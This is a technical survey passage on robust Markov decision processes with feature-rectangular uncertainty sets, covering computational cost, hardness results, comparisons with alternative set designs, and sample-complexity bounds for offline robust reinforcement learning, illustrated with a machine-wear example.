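Suppose one backward step has S states, A actions and TV balls. With a ball around the row of every state-action pair, we sort the S next-state values once and then go through the S nominal probabilities of each of the SA pairs, which takes about S²A operations. With a feature-rectangular set, we also sort once, but then go through the S entries of only d nominal factors, which takes dS operations. Combining the d results for every pair takes another dSA. For 10,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features, the step takes a billion operations with the per-pair set and about 2.2 million with the feature-rectangular set, leaving out the sorting.

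KL balls require a pass through the probabilities for each trial value of β, which multiplies the computation for the minimisations in both kinds of set. For factor sets described by general linear constraints, Goyal and Grand-Clement's algorithm solves d linear programs in each round. Their bound on the time to evaluate a fixed policy to accuracy ε in a discounted problem grows as dS³ log²(1/ε).

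The term dSA remains because the planner must still compare all the actions in every state. When there are too many states to list, the planner can work with a dataset of K episodes. It then needs V_{h+1} only at the K next states in the data for step h, and these values take about KAd operations to compute. The regression takes about Kd² + d³ more, and each of the d searches over α then goes through the K capped values. These counts grow with K and A but do not depend on S. If actions are continuous, finding the best action at each of these states is itself an optimisation problem.

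### When the reward depends on the next state

In his lecture notes, Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy on a feature-rectangular set is NP-hard in general, even with one factor, but Goyal and Grand-Clément give a polynomial-time algorithm. The two results concern different rewards, since the notes allow a reward r(s,a,s') that depends on the next state, while the earlier paper's reward depends only on the state and action.

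The hardness proof uses the problem of finding a large clique, a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. The states are the vertices plus a start state. There is one action, and from every state the process moves to a vertex drawn from the same distribution p, which can be any distribution over the vertices. A move between two different vertices earns 0 if an edge joins them and 1 if not, and staying at a vertex also earns 1.

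After the first move, the current vertex and the next one are independent draws from p, so the expected reward of each move is the probability that the two are not neighbours. The proof uses a discount factor of ½ and gives the first move no reward, so the total return equals this probability. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its lowest value is 1/ω, where ω is the number of vertices in the largest clique, and the adversary attains it by spreading p evenly over that clique. In a triangle, for example, the two draws coincide with probability 1/3 and are otherwise neighbours. Deciding whether the worst-case return is at most 1/k is therefore the same as deciding whether the graph has a clique of k vertices, which is NP-hard. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof.

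The derivation breaks down at the minimisation for each factor. With a reward that depends on the next state, the pair (s,a) needs the lowest value of

Σ_i φ_i(s,a) Σ_{s'} μ_i(s') [r_h(s,a,s') + V_{h+1}(s')].

The bracket now depends on s and a, so the worst choice of the same factor may differ between state-action pairs. In the clique example, the recursion lets each vertex move to one of its own neighbours, so it gives a return of 0 whenever every vertex has a neighbour, although the true worst case is 1/ω. The product version of the set attains 0, so the two versions no longer have equal values. The recursion still gives a lower bound, but it can be loose.

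The clique proof also requires p to stay the same throughout. If it may change from step to step, as in the H-step sets defined earlier, the adversary can send the process back and forth between two neighbouring vertices and get a return of 0. The proof therefore does not cover those sets directly, but the separate minimisations fail there too. Suppose the process is equally likely to be in either of two states, and its next state is the first with probability p, regardless of the current state. Staying in the same state earns 1, changing state earns 0, and p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The recursion gives each state a worst case of 0.4, using p = 0.4 for the first state and p = 0.6 for the second. But for any single p, the expected reward is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5.

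Memory can also become useful. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one factor, where every move to the first state has the same unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. One action does better if the process stays in its current state, and the other does better if it moves. The best memoryless policy chooses the first action with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of −1/3 per step whatever p is. A better policy does the same for two steps. From then on, it acts as if p is large if the first move led to the first state, and as if p is small otherwise. Its expected reward after those two steps is −p(1 − p) per step, which is never below −1/4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return rises from −3.33 to about −2.66.

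In an ordinary MDP, we can replace a reward r(s,a,s') that depends on the next state with its expectation. With an uncertain model, this expectation changes with the transition probabilities. Another standard method records the last move in the state, so that the reward depends on the state alone. This works for per-pair sets but not in general for feature-rectangular ones, because once the last move is recorded, different state-action pairs lead to different states and no longer mix the same factors.

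However, if a reward that depends on the next state has the form r(s,a) + g(s'), we can add g to V_{h+1}, and all state-action pairs again have the same worst factors. The safety encoding meets this condition because its only reward comes at the end and depends on the last state. The learning setup of Ma and colleagues also meets it because its reward is linear in φ(s,a).

### Which sets allow the recursion

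Grand-Clément, Si and Wang look for necessary and sufficient conditions on the uncertainty set for the recursion to give the worst case (*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2024). They note that several papers build the assumption about the reward into their models without stating it as an assumption.

Their condition applies to compact sets. With arbitrary rewards, each state may have its own linear objective over the transition probabilities of its actions. The recursion is correct for all rewards exactly when, for every choice of these objectives, one model in the set minimises all of them.

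This explains why only s-rectangular sets qualify among compact convex ones. Choose one corner of each state's own set of possible rows, and give each state an objective that only this corner minimises. The single model that minimises all the objectives must then combine the chosen corners, so the uncertainty set contains every combination of corners. By convexity, it contains every other combination of rows as well. (Some corners have no objective that singles them out, but they are limits of corners that do.)

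If the uncertainty set is not convex, the recursion can be correct even when the set is not s-rectangular. With two states and one action, a model consists of two probabilities, one for each state. The set containing (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and (½,½) is not s-rectangular, because it contains (0,0) and (½,½) but not (0,½). The recursion is still correct because (½,½) is never the only minimiser of a linear objective.

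If the reward does not depend on the next state, all states have the same next values, and their objectives differ only in how the policy weights the actions. The condition is then easier to meet, and feature-rectangular sets meet it, as does a larger class that Grand-Clément and colleagues call generalised rectangular. This class extends the earlier set with varying weights by letting the weights of all actions in a state vary jointly. The minimisation is first over the factors, which gives the numbers z_{h,i}, and then over the weights in each state.

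In the machine example, suppose the chance of a heavy shift when a worn machine runs slowly is only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.5. At step 2, the worst weight for a heavy shift is 0.5, and the value of slow running in the worn state falls from 0.87 to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85. The factor values 0.95 and 0.75 stay the same.

The class contains every compact s-rectangular set, because each factor can put all its mass on one state, which makes the weights the transition probabilities. A modeller can also use shared factors for some states and an s-rectangular set for the rest. However, the best policy may have to randomise, as it may for s-rectangular sets. The set may also be non-convex, because its members are products of weights and factors that both vary. In that case the recursion still finds the best memoryless policy, but a policy with memory may do better.

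Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that sets meeting the easier condition do not offer a genuinely different assessment of a policy, because any such set gives every memoryless policy the same robust value as the smallest s-rectangular set containing it. The links between states alone do not change the robust value, although Goyal and Grand-Clément had presented them as a way to make the worst case less pessimistic. Any reduction in pessimism must come from the size of each row's own range, which can be smaller than a ball of the same radius around that row. The computational advantage remains, since the recursion still needs only d minimisations per step.

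## How much less pessimistic is it than a set built per state-action pair?

At the same radius, a feature-rectangular set never gives a lower robust value than a per-pair set, because each of its rows can move only within part of the ball that the per-pair set allows. The size of the improvement depends on the distance. In the machine example, TV balls give almost none, while KL balls cut the added risk of failure in a single shift by nearly half.

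### Every row stays inside the per-pair ball

Take a state-action pair with weights φ_1, …, φ_d. Suppose the factors move from their nominal values μ⁰_i to μ_i, each by at most ρ. Then

D(Σ_i φ_i μ_i, Σ_i φ_i μ⁰_i) ≤ Σ_i φ_i D(μ_i, μ⁰_i) ≤ Σ_i φ_i ρ = ρ.

The first inequality holds because the distance is jointly convex, which means that the distance between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the distances between their components. The second holds because the weights are non-negative, and the final equality because they sum to one. The left-hand side is the distance the row has moved, so the row lies in the ball of radius ρ around its nominal value.

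For TV, joint convexity is the triangle inequality, applied to each next state and then summed. For KL, it follows from the log-sum inequality, which says that for positive numbers a_i and b_i,

Σ_i a_i log(a_i/b_i) ≥ (Σ_i a_i) log(Σ_i a_i / Σ_i b_i).

If we set a_i = φ_i μ_i(s') and b_i = φ_i μ⁰_i(s'), then φ_i cancels inside the logarithm on the left, and summing over s' gives the result. A similar argument works for the chi-square divergence.

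Every model in the feature-rectangular set therefore belongs to the per-pair set, so for every policy and reward, the worst-case value over the feature-rectangular set is at least as high as over the per-pair set. When rewards do not depend on the next state, tying the rows together does not change the robust value of any policy, so the improvement comes entirely from the smaller set of rows allowed for each pair.

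The condition "at the same radius" matters because limiting how far each factor can move is a different assumption from limiting how far each row can move. Suppose an engineer knows only that no row of the machine's model has moved by more than 0.05 in TV. The largest weight on the heavy-shift factor is 0.8, for a worn machine running fast, so this factor could have moved by 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625 while the light-shift factor stayed where it was. The resulting model is still a mixture of two factors, but it lies outside the feature-rectangular set of radius 0.05. The engineer would have to enlarge the set to include it, and would lose some of the reduction in pessimism.

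### The machine under both sets

The table gives the worst-case probability that the machine survives two shifts when the operator runs it slowly, which is the best policy in every case.

| Uncertainty set | Worn machine, feature-rectangular | Worn machine, per-pair | Good machine, feature-rectangular | Good machine, per-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
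| TV, radius 0.05 | 0.8025 | 0.8025 | 0.8945 | 0.8945 |
| TV, radius 0.3 | 0.413 | 0.410 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| KL, radius 0.05 | 0.822 | 0.771 | 0.972 | 0.963 |

The two TV sets give the same result at radius 0.05 because in both, the adversary moves 0.05 of probability from the good state, which has the highest value, to the failed state. Each factor puts at least 0.05 on the good state, so the adversary can move 0.05 in every factor, which moves exactly 0.05 in the mixed row.

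The dual formulas show when the two sets differ. With a fail state of value zero, the worst expected next values for a pair are

feature-rectangular: Σ_i φ_i max_α { E_i[min(V, α)] − ρα }

per-pair: max_α { Σ_i φ_i E_i[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

The first formula allows a separate level α for each factor, while the second uses one level for the whole row. The values are equal if the same α is best for every factor with positive weight. At radius 0.3, the heavy-shift factor has only 0.2 probability on the good state, so the adversary must take the remaining 0.1 from the worn state, which has a lower value. The best α is now 0.62 for heavy shifts and 0.7 for light ones, but using separate levels raises the robust value by only 0.003.

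TV balls give a larger improvement when the factors lead to states of very different value. Suppose a pair puts weight ½ on each of two factors, one leading to a state with survival probability 1 and the other to a state with survival probability 0.2, so the nominal value is 0.6. With a radius of 0.3, the per-pair adversary moves 0.3 of the probability from the better state to failure, which leaves a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The feature-rectangular adversary has to take 0.3 from each factor separately, so half of the mass it moves comes from the worse state, and the value is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.42.

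With KL balls, the two sets differ even over one shift. A worn machine running slowly fails with nominal probability 0.08, and the per-pair ball of radius 0.05 lets this rise to about 0.178. In the feature-rectangular set, a light shift's failure probability is nominally zero and must stay zero. A heavy shift's can rise from 0.2 to about 0.335. Heavy shifts have weight 0.4, so the machine's worst-case failure probability is about 0.134. This worst-case row is only about 0.018 from its nominal value in KL divergence, well within the per-pair radius of 0.05. The lower worst-case risk is therefore justified only if light shifts really never cause failure.

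A feature-rectangular set can also give each factor its own radius. If the engineer has ample evidence about light shifts and sets their TV radius to zero, while keeping 0.05 for heavy shifts, the failure probability of a worn machine running slowly rises by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A per-pair set would need a separate radius for each row, computed from the weights, to reflect the same choice.

### Fitting a line to per-pair values

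Besides giving smaller rows, putting the balls around the factors removes the need to fit a line to per-pair worst-case values. In the bandit example of Ma and colleagues, fitting that line puts two actions in the wrong order. Action 0 draws its reward from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, action 1 from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and an action in between from a mixture of the two. Action 0 has a higher worst-case value than action 1 under per-pair KL balls, but a lower one on the fitted line.

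This can happen because joint convexity makes the per-pair worst-case value a convex function of the weights, so the values of mixed actions fall below the straight line between the values of the two pure actions. These lower values pull down a least-squares line, which can end up too low at both pure actions.

Simpler numbers show the reversal. Suppose action 0 always pays 0.31, action 1 pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the set is a chi-square ball of radius 0.16. The worst-case mean is then the nominal mean minus 0.4 standard deviations:

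| Action a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pair worst case | 0.310 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| Fitted line | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Feature-rectangular worst case | 0.310 | 0.3075 | 0.305 | 0.3025 | 0.300 |

Action 0 is better than action 1, but the fitted line gives it a slightly lower value. The per-pair value drops quickly when a little of the risky action is mixed in, so it is lower at 0.25 than at 0.75. This difference tilts the line upward slightly more than the gap between actions 0 and 1 tilts it downward. The feature-rectangular values rank the two actions correctly.

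Ma and colleagues also compared their algorithm with one such fitting method, by Tamar and colleagues, on a simulated problem of when to exercise a financial option. With 61 features, their algorithm's estimates were closer to the optimal value at every dataset size they tried. With 1,000 episodes, it finished in under 10 seconds, while the fitting method took more than 1,000 seconds because it solves a separate worst-case problem for each sample.

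### Two numerical studies

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured the reduction in pessimism on two small problems. They compared a feature-rectangular set with an s-rectangular one, in which the rows of all actions in a state vary jointly, but did not test a set built per state-action pair. Neither of the sets they compared contains the other, so the convexity argument does not show which is less pessimistic.

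In the first problem, an operator chooses whether to repair a machine with eight stages of wear and two repair states, and the discount factor is 0.8. In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with five health states and an absorbing state for death. Stronger doses earn less reward, and the discount factor is 0.95. The authors fitted 12 factors to the 20 rows of the first problem and 8 factors to the 15 uncertain rows of the second, plus a fixed factor for death.

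Both sets let each probability change by at most τ and limit the sum of the absolute changes. With S states and A actions, this sum can be at most √S·τ for each factor in the feature-rectangular set and √(SA)·τ for all the rows of a state together in the s-rectangular set. The table gives results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 under that model. Each worst case is over the set named in its column.

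| | Machine, feature-rectangular | Machine, s-rectangular | Health, feature-rectangular | Health, s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy, nominal model | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, mean over random low-rank changes | 99.86 | 97.69 | 91.26 | 87.26 |
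| Robust policy, mean over random unstructured changes | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The first row compares the two sets under the same policy, and the feature-rectangular set gives a higher worst case in both problems. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that it is less conservative. Part of the difference comes from the limits on total change. A deterministic policy uses only one action in each state, so the s-rectangular adversary can apply all the change allowed for the state to that action's row. In the machine problem this limit is √20·τ ≈ 4.5τ, compared with √10·τ ≈ 3.2τ for a factor. The s-rectangular set would be more pessimistic for such a policy even if the factors had no structure in common.

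In the health problem, the robust policy for the s-rectangular set has a higher worst-case reward over its own set (38.69) than the feature-rectangular policy has over its own (36.56). This is probably because the s-rectangular policy can randomise, which forces the adversary to divide one allowance among several actions. Goyal and Grand-Clement suggest that it gains this advantage by doing worse under other models. In support of this, they drew 10,000 models at random around the nominal one and found that the feature-rectangular policy had a higher average reward, whether the changes had a low-rank structure or varied independently in every entry.

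These averages do not show that robust planning helps when the changes are random. In the machine problem, the feature-rectangular robust policy was identical to the nominal policy at all three values of τ (0.05, 0.07 and 0.09), so ignoring the uncertainty would have given the same advantage. In the health problem, the two policies had the same nominal and worst-case rewards at τ = 0.05. At larger values of τ, the robust policy's nominal reward was about 7% lower, and its worst-case reward was higher by about one point or less.

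### The pessimism that remains

A feature-rectangular set still contains models that a modeller may have reason to exclude. Because the factors move independently, they can all be at their worst at the same time. Suppose the engineer believes that the TV movements of the light-shift and heavy-shift factors add up to at most 0.05. For a worn machine running slowly, the adversary would then move only the light-shift factor, which has the larger weight, and the probability of failure in one shift would rise from 0.08 to 0.11. The feature-rectangular set lets both factors move by 0.05, which raises the probability to 0.13.

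The extra constraint also invalidates the recursion, because no single choice of factors is worst for every state-action pair. For a worn machine running fast, for example, the adversary would prefer to move the heavy-shift factor. Goyal and Grand-Clement leave open whether the problem is tractable when the factors are linked but their number is fixed.

The factors can also change from one step to the next, which adds unnecessary pessimism if the real system never changes. The added pessimism is tiny in the machine example. With KL balls of radius 0.05, the worst heavy-shift factor is (0.154, 0.512, 0.334) at the first step and (0.166, 0.499, 0.335) at the second. Using the first of these at both steps gives a survival probability within 0.001 of the robust value. The added pessimism can be larger when the ranking of the states depends on how much time is left, because the adversary can then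 steer towards one state early and another late. With TV balls and a fail state, the bound is also multiplied by 1 − ρ or less at every step, however the factors are chosen.

### Moving the weights instead of the factors

One alternative exchanges the known and unknown parts of the mixture. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that each state-action pair has d known next-state distributions, called modes, and that the unknown part is a single vector of weights θ. Writing m_i(·|s,a) for the modes, the model at a given step is

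P(s'|s,a) = Σ_i θ_i m_i(s'|s,a),

where θ is a probability vector, the same for every pair in the nominal model. The uncertainty set contains the rows obtained by moving θ within a ball of radius ρ around its nominal value.

Suppose the machine processes soft material with probability 0.8 and hard material with probability 0.2. A worn machine running slowly has next-state probabilities (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) with soft material and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) with hard material. The mixture is (0.62, 0.3, 0.08), the same nominal row as before. If the weights can move by 0.05 in TV, the probability of hard material rises to at most 0.25, and the probability of failure to at most 0.0875. With balls of the same radius around the factors or the row instead, the probability of failure can reach 0.13.

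The smaller increase comes from a stronger assumption. If hard material itself became more damaging, so that failure after it rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the row's failure probability would be 0.1, which is outside the linear mixture set. Liu and Xu caution that their set is not always less conservative, and that comparing it directly with the others is unfair because each relies on different prior knowledge. They give one example in which the smallest TV ball that is centered on the row and covers their set is strictly larger than that set, and another in which the smallest feature-rectangular set that covers it is also strictly larger.

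The worst weights depend on the state-action pair, because the adversary moves weight from the mode with the highest expected next value to the one with the lowest, and these modes may differ between states. The planner must therefore solve one minimisation for every pair, rather than one for each of the d factors. Liu and Xu's definition allows different weights for each pair, which keeps the recursion exact. But if the real weights are common to all pairs, as in a factory with one supply of material, the value may be too low. With feature-rectangular sets, the shared and separate versions give the same value.

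Liu and Xu also bound the suboptimality gap of a policy learned from K episodes of data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds are

TV: d H² C / √K

KL: d H² C e^{H/λ₀} / (ρ√K)

chi-square: d (√ρ H³ + H²) C / √K,

where C measures how well the data cover the situations that the best robust policy would meet, and λ₀ is an assumed lower bound on the best β in the KL dual. The proofs also assume that every next state that can occur has at least some minimum probability. The algorithm they analyse must solve a planning problem for which they have no efficient method, so for their experiments they used two simpler algorithms that the bounds do not cover.

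The experiments use a simulated problem with five states, 16 actions and three steps. Liu and Xu learned policies from 500 episodes, then changed the weights at the first step. When the change was large, all the robust policies earned more than the non-robust ones. This supports planning pessimistically under a large shift, but it is little help in choosing a set, because the experiments do not test whether a carefully sized set describes the shift. In the main experiment, the nominal weights were (0, 0.9, 0.1) and the test weights were (q, 1 − q, 0). Any positive q gives weight to a mode that the nominal model excludes, so the KL and chi-square sets around the true nominal weights do not contain the test model at any radius. The KL radii were 5 and 10, but a distribution on the other two modes has a divergence of at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, so these sets allowed any split of the weight between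 those two modes.

### Charging for deviations instead of forbidding them

The other alternative keeps the uncertain factors but drops the balls. In Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, the adversary can choose any factor distributions, but each choice adds a penalty to the policy's return. The penalty at a pair (s,a) is λ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) D(μ_i, μ⁰_i), and a smaller λ makes deviations cheaper and the policy more cautious. The recursion still works one factor at a time, with

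z_{h,i} = min_μ { Σ_{s'} μ(s') V_{h+1}(s') + λ D(μ, μ⁰_i) }.

This has a closed form for two of the three distances:

TV: z_{h,i} = E_i[min(V_{h+1}, V_min + λ)]

KL: z_{h,i} = −λ log E_i[exp(−V_{h+1}/λ)].

The planner no longer needs to search for the best α or β for each factor at each step, except in the chi-square version, which still searches for the α that maximizes E_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)] − Var_i[min(V_{h+1}, α)]/(4λ).

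Tang and colleagues designed the penalty on factors to be less conservative than a penalty on whole rows. It can't be more conservative, because joint convexity makes the penalty for any given row at least as large when it is applied to the factors. For KL it is often strictly less conservative. With λ = 1, the value of running a worn machine slowly for one shift is 0.882 with the penalty on factors and 0.871 with the penalty on the row. For TV the two values are always equal. The cap V_min + λ is the same for every factor, so averaging the capped values over the factors gives the same number as averaging them over the row.

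In safety problems, the adversary's choice under the TV penalty also changes abruptly, at λ = 1. Moving probability from a safe final state to the fail state adds λ per unit to the penalty and lowers the expected value by 1 per unit. If λ is greater than 1, the adversary moves nothing and the value is the nominal safety probability. If λ is less than 1, it moves all the probability at the last step, so its preferred model is certain failure and the value is λ times the nominal one. Under the KL penalty, the adversary's choice changes gradually.

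For a policy learned from K episodes, Tang and colleagues prove bounds on the gap of order d²H²/√K for TV, √λ e^{H/λ} d² H^{3/2}/√K for KL and d²H³(1 + 1/λ)/√K for chi-square, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant for data coverage. The KL bound does not need the assumption about the best β required for hard KL balls, since the modeller chooses λ directly. But it grows exponentially in H/λ, so the guarantee is also weak here for strong pessimism over a long horizon.

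In a simulated problem with 100 episodes of data, the penalised policies did worse than a non-robust one under small changes to the environment and better under large ones. In the option problem, which had 20 steps, the TV and KL versions of the penalised method took about as long as the non-robust algorithm and less time than the algorithms for hard TV and KL balls. For each λ tested, some TV radius gave almost the same performance. This suggests that the two methods can produce similar policies, though finding the λ that matches a given radius still takes trial and error.

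A penalised value includes the penalties, so it is not a worst-case probability, but it can be turned into a lower bound for a ball. If every factor stays within ρ of its nominal value, the penalties over H steps add up to at most λρH, so the policy's true value is at least the penalised value minus λρH. With TV, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the penalised value for a worn machine over two shifts equals the nominal 0.896, so the bound is 0.896 − 0.1 = 0.796. The hard TV ball gives a higher value, 0.8025, because its dual allows a different α for each factor and step.

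## How much data does it take to learn a robust policy from a fixed dataset?

The calculations so far assumed that the nominal factor distributions are known. Usually a planner has to estimate them, often from a fixed record of K episodes that an earlier policy, the behaviour policy, generated in the nominal model. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which the planner cannot collect more data. For TV balls, if the record covers the features well, the number of episodes needed grows with the number of features d and steps H but not with the number of states, and the suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The guarantees for KL balls are weaker.

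*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two mismatches that make the problem hard. The behaviour policy may rarely have taken the actions a good policy would take, and all the data come from the nominal model although the planner cares about perturbed ones. Ordinary offline learning has only the first mismatch.

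### DRPVI, step by step

*Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) introduces DRPVI (distributionally robust pessimistic value iteration). The algorithm uses TV balls and takes the features and rewards as known. It works backwards from a final value of zero. At step h, given an estimate V̂_{h+1} of the next value, it does the following.

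1. It runs a ridge regression, which is least squares with a small charge for large coefficients. For a trial level α, it caps the value of each recorded next state at α and regresses the capped values on the features:

   ẑ(α) = Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ_τ min(V̂_{h+1}(s'_τ), α), with Λ = I + Σ_τ φ_τ φ_τᵀ.

   Here φ_τ is the feature vector of the state-action pair in episode τ at step h, s'_τ is the state that followed, and I is the identity matrix. The i-th entry ẑ_i(α) estimates the expected capped value under factor i.
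2. For each feature i, it searches for the α between 0 and H that maximises ẑ_i(α) − ρα. This is the TV dual with a fail state. The result, ẑ_i, is the estimated worst case for factor i.
3. It computes a pessimism penalty for each state-action pair:

Γ_h(s,a) = β Σ_i φ_i(s,a) √((Λ⁻¹)_ii).
4. It sets Q̂_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_i φ_i(s,a) ẑ_i − Γ_h(s,a), clips the result between 0 and H − h + 1, and chooses the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state. That highest value becomes V̂_h.

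The matrix Λ does not depend on α, so a new trial level changes only the sum on the right of the regression formula.

The penalty is large for state-action pairs whose features are rare in the dataset, so the policy avoids them unless they look much better than the alternatives. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) had already subtracted this kind of penalty for problems small enough to list every state.

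### Why the penalty adds up over features

In ordinary linear offline learning, a single regression estimates all the coefficients. The error in the Q-function is the inner product of the feature vector and one vector of coefficient errors, and the usual penalty is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). This penalty is small whenever the dataset contains many state-action pairs with similar feature vectors, even if the data do not determine the individual factors.

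DRPVI takes each entry i from the regression at level α_i. Errors from different regressions need not cancel, so Liu and Xu bound the error in each entry separately and add the bounds. By the triangle inequality, the sum is at least as large as the ordinary penalty with the same β.

In the machine example, suppose the record for some step contains 100 visits to a good machine running fast, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and 100 to a worn machine running slowly, with weights (0.6, 0.4). For the good machine running fast, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is about 0.086, but the sum over features is about 0.504, almost six times as large. This record gives a good estimate of the average of the two factors but hardly separates light shifts from heavy ones. With 100 purely light shifts and 100 purely heavy ones instead, the two values would be 0.070 and 0.100.

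The ordinary penalty would be enough if a single α were best for every factor in both the true and the estimated dual, because all the entries would then come from one regression. The machine's true duals have this property at radius 0.05, but a planner who is still estimating the factors cannot know this in advance.

### From the penalty to the gap

Suppose the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair. The estimated value V̂ then never exceeds the learned policy's true robust value. For the best robust policy π*, the estimate is too low by at most 2Γ_h at each step. Since the learned policy is greedy for Q̂, its gap satisfies

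gap ≤ 2 max_{P ∈ U} Σ_h E_{π*,P}[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)].

The expectation is over the trajectories of π*, so the dataset need not cover actions that only bad policies take. The maximum appears because the shortfalls accumulate under the model in the uncertainty set that is worst for V̂. That model depends on the estimate, so the proof allows for every model in the set.

Proving that the penalty bounds the error is hard because V̂_{h+1} comes from the same episodes as the regression that uses it. A bound that holds for every function V̂_{h+1} could be would solve this problem, but it multiplies the penalty by about √d. Liu and Xu instead split V̂_{h+1} into the true optimal robust value, which is a fixed function, and a remainder, which is small when there is enough data. Only the remainder then needs a bound that covers every possible function, so β can be 4H√(d log(2dH²K/δ)), where 1 − δ is the confidence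 level.

The bound depends on κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under the behaviour policy, which measures how well the dataset covers the least-covered direction in feature space. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is of order √d H²/√(κK). Because the weights in φ sum to one, κ is at most 1/d. If κ is a constant fraction of 1/d, the gap is of order dH²/√K.

The theorem also requires K to exceed 20,449 d²H²/κ. For the machine, which has three features and two steps, this is at least 2.2 million episodes, even with the best possible coverage.

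### The bounds in order

Ma and colleagues announced the first bounds for a finite dataset, using KL balls. Their algorithm DRVI-L is for datasets that explore every feature, and its stated gap is of order √d/√K. A second algorithm, PDRVI-L, subtracts a pessimism penalty and needs good coverage only of the optimal policy, with a stated gap of order d^{3/2}/√K. They also gave guarantees for transitions that are not exactly linear. The √d in the first rate understates the dependence on d, because the bound also depends on an assumed constant lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, which cannot exceed 1/d.

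Liu and Xu report technical flaws in Ma and colleagues' proofs of their theorems and two main lemmas, which link the gap to the estimation error. They also find the assumption about the KL dual variable ambiguous and possibly too strong to be realistic. The rates should therefore count as claims without an accepted proof.

Blanchet and colleagues proposed a general principle called double pessimism. The planner finds the transition models consistent with the data, judges each policy by its worst value over all these models and the uncertainty set around each, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The principle covers models far beyond linear ones, including some based on neural networks, and needs only partial coverage. But the method has to solve this nested problem over whole policies, and Liu and Xu object that it needs strong oracles, meaning subroutines that nobody knows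 how to run efficiently.

Two computationally tractable algorithms, DRPVI and DROP, then reached a gap of order dH²/√K. DROP comes from *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024). It uses the same penalty as DRPVI, but it also estimates the rewards and subsamples the dataset so that the regressions at different steps are independent. Its basic bound needs no coverage assumption because the bound contains Λ, which makes it large when coverage is poor.

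| Method | Distance | Order of the gap | Condition on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRVI-L, Ma and colleagues | KL | √d/√K (H omitted; proof disputed) | explores every feature |
| PDRVI-L, Ma and colleagues | KL | d^{3/2}/√K (H omitted; proof disputed) | covers the optimal policy |
| Double pessimism, Blanchet and colleagues | TV | d²H²√C₁/√K | partial coverage, C₁ finite |
| DROP, Wang and colleagues | TV | dH²√C/√K | partial coverage, C finite |
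| DRPVI, Liu and Xu | TV | dH²/√K | κ a constant fraction of 1/d |
| VA-DRPVI, Liu and Xu | TV | dH·min(1/ρ, H)/√K | κ a constant fraction of 1/d |

C₁ and C measure how much the features used by the best robust policy differ from those in the dataset, and C is at most dC₁. The rates for DROP and DRPVI look the same in the table if C is treated as a constant, but C often grows with d. If each step uses one feature, and both the dataset and the best policy use all d features equally often, then C = d and the formula gives d^{3/2}H²/√K. A separate bound for full coverage gives DROP a rate of dH²/√K in this case.

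The constants in DROP's full-coverage bound are large. Even with the best possible coverage, the bound requires about 3.8 billion episodes to guarantee a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence for a machine with three features and two steps. It shows how the data requirement grows with d and H, but it does not give a realistic number of episodes.

### The shrinking range of values

VA-DRPVI, the variance-aware version of DRPVI, improves on the factor H² by using a property of TV balls. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of the best and worst states in an ordinary MDP can differ by as much as H. Under a TV ball the difference is smaller, because the adversary can always replace a share ρ of every factor with the worst next state, so all state-action pairs share an outcome of probability ρ.

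Let D_h be the largest robust value at step h minus the smallest. One step adds at most 1 to the difference through the reward, and the shared outcome shrinks the rest, so

D_h ≤ 1 + (1 − ρ)D_{h+1}, which gives D_h ≤ (1 − (1 − ρ)^{H−h+1})/ρ ≤ min(1/ρ, H).

For ρ = 0.05 and H = 100, the range at the first step is at most 19.9, compared with 100 without the adversary.

When the range is smaller, next-state values vary less, so the regressions are more accurate and DRPVI's penalty is larger than necessary. VA-DRPVI first runs DRPVI on a separate dataset to get rough values. From these it estimates the variance of the next value for each state-action pair, using one regression for the capped values and another for their squares. It then repeats the backward pass, weighting every episode by the inverse of its estimated variance. This reduces the penalty coefficient from order √d·H to order √d,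 but K must be at least of order d²H⁶/κ, which is demanding for long horizons. Liu and Xu also give a version that needs less computation because it uses a single variance estimate for all levels α, with the same guarantee. Wang and colleagues have a similar variant, DROP-V, whose theorem assumes that √d is at least H.

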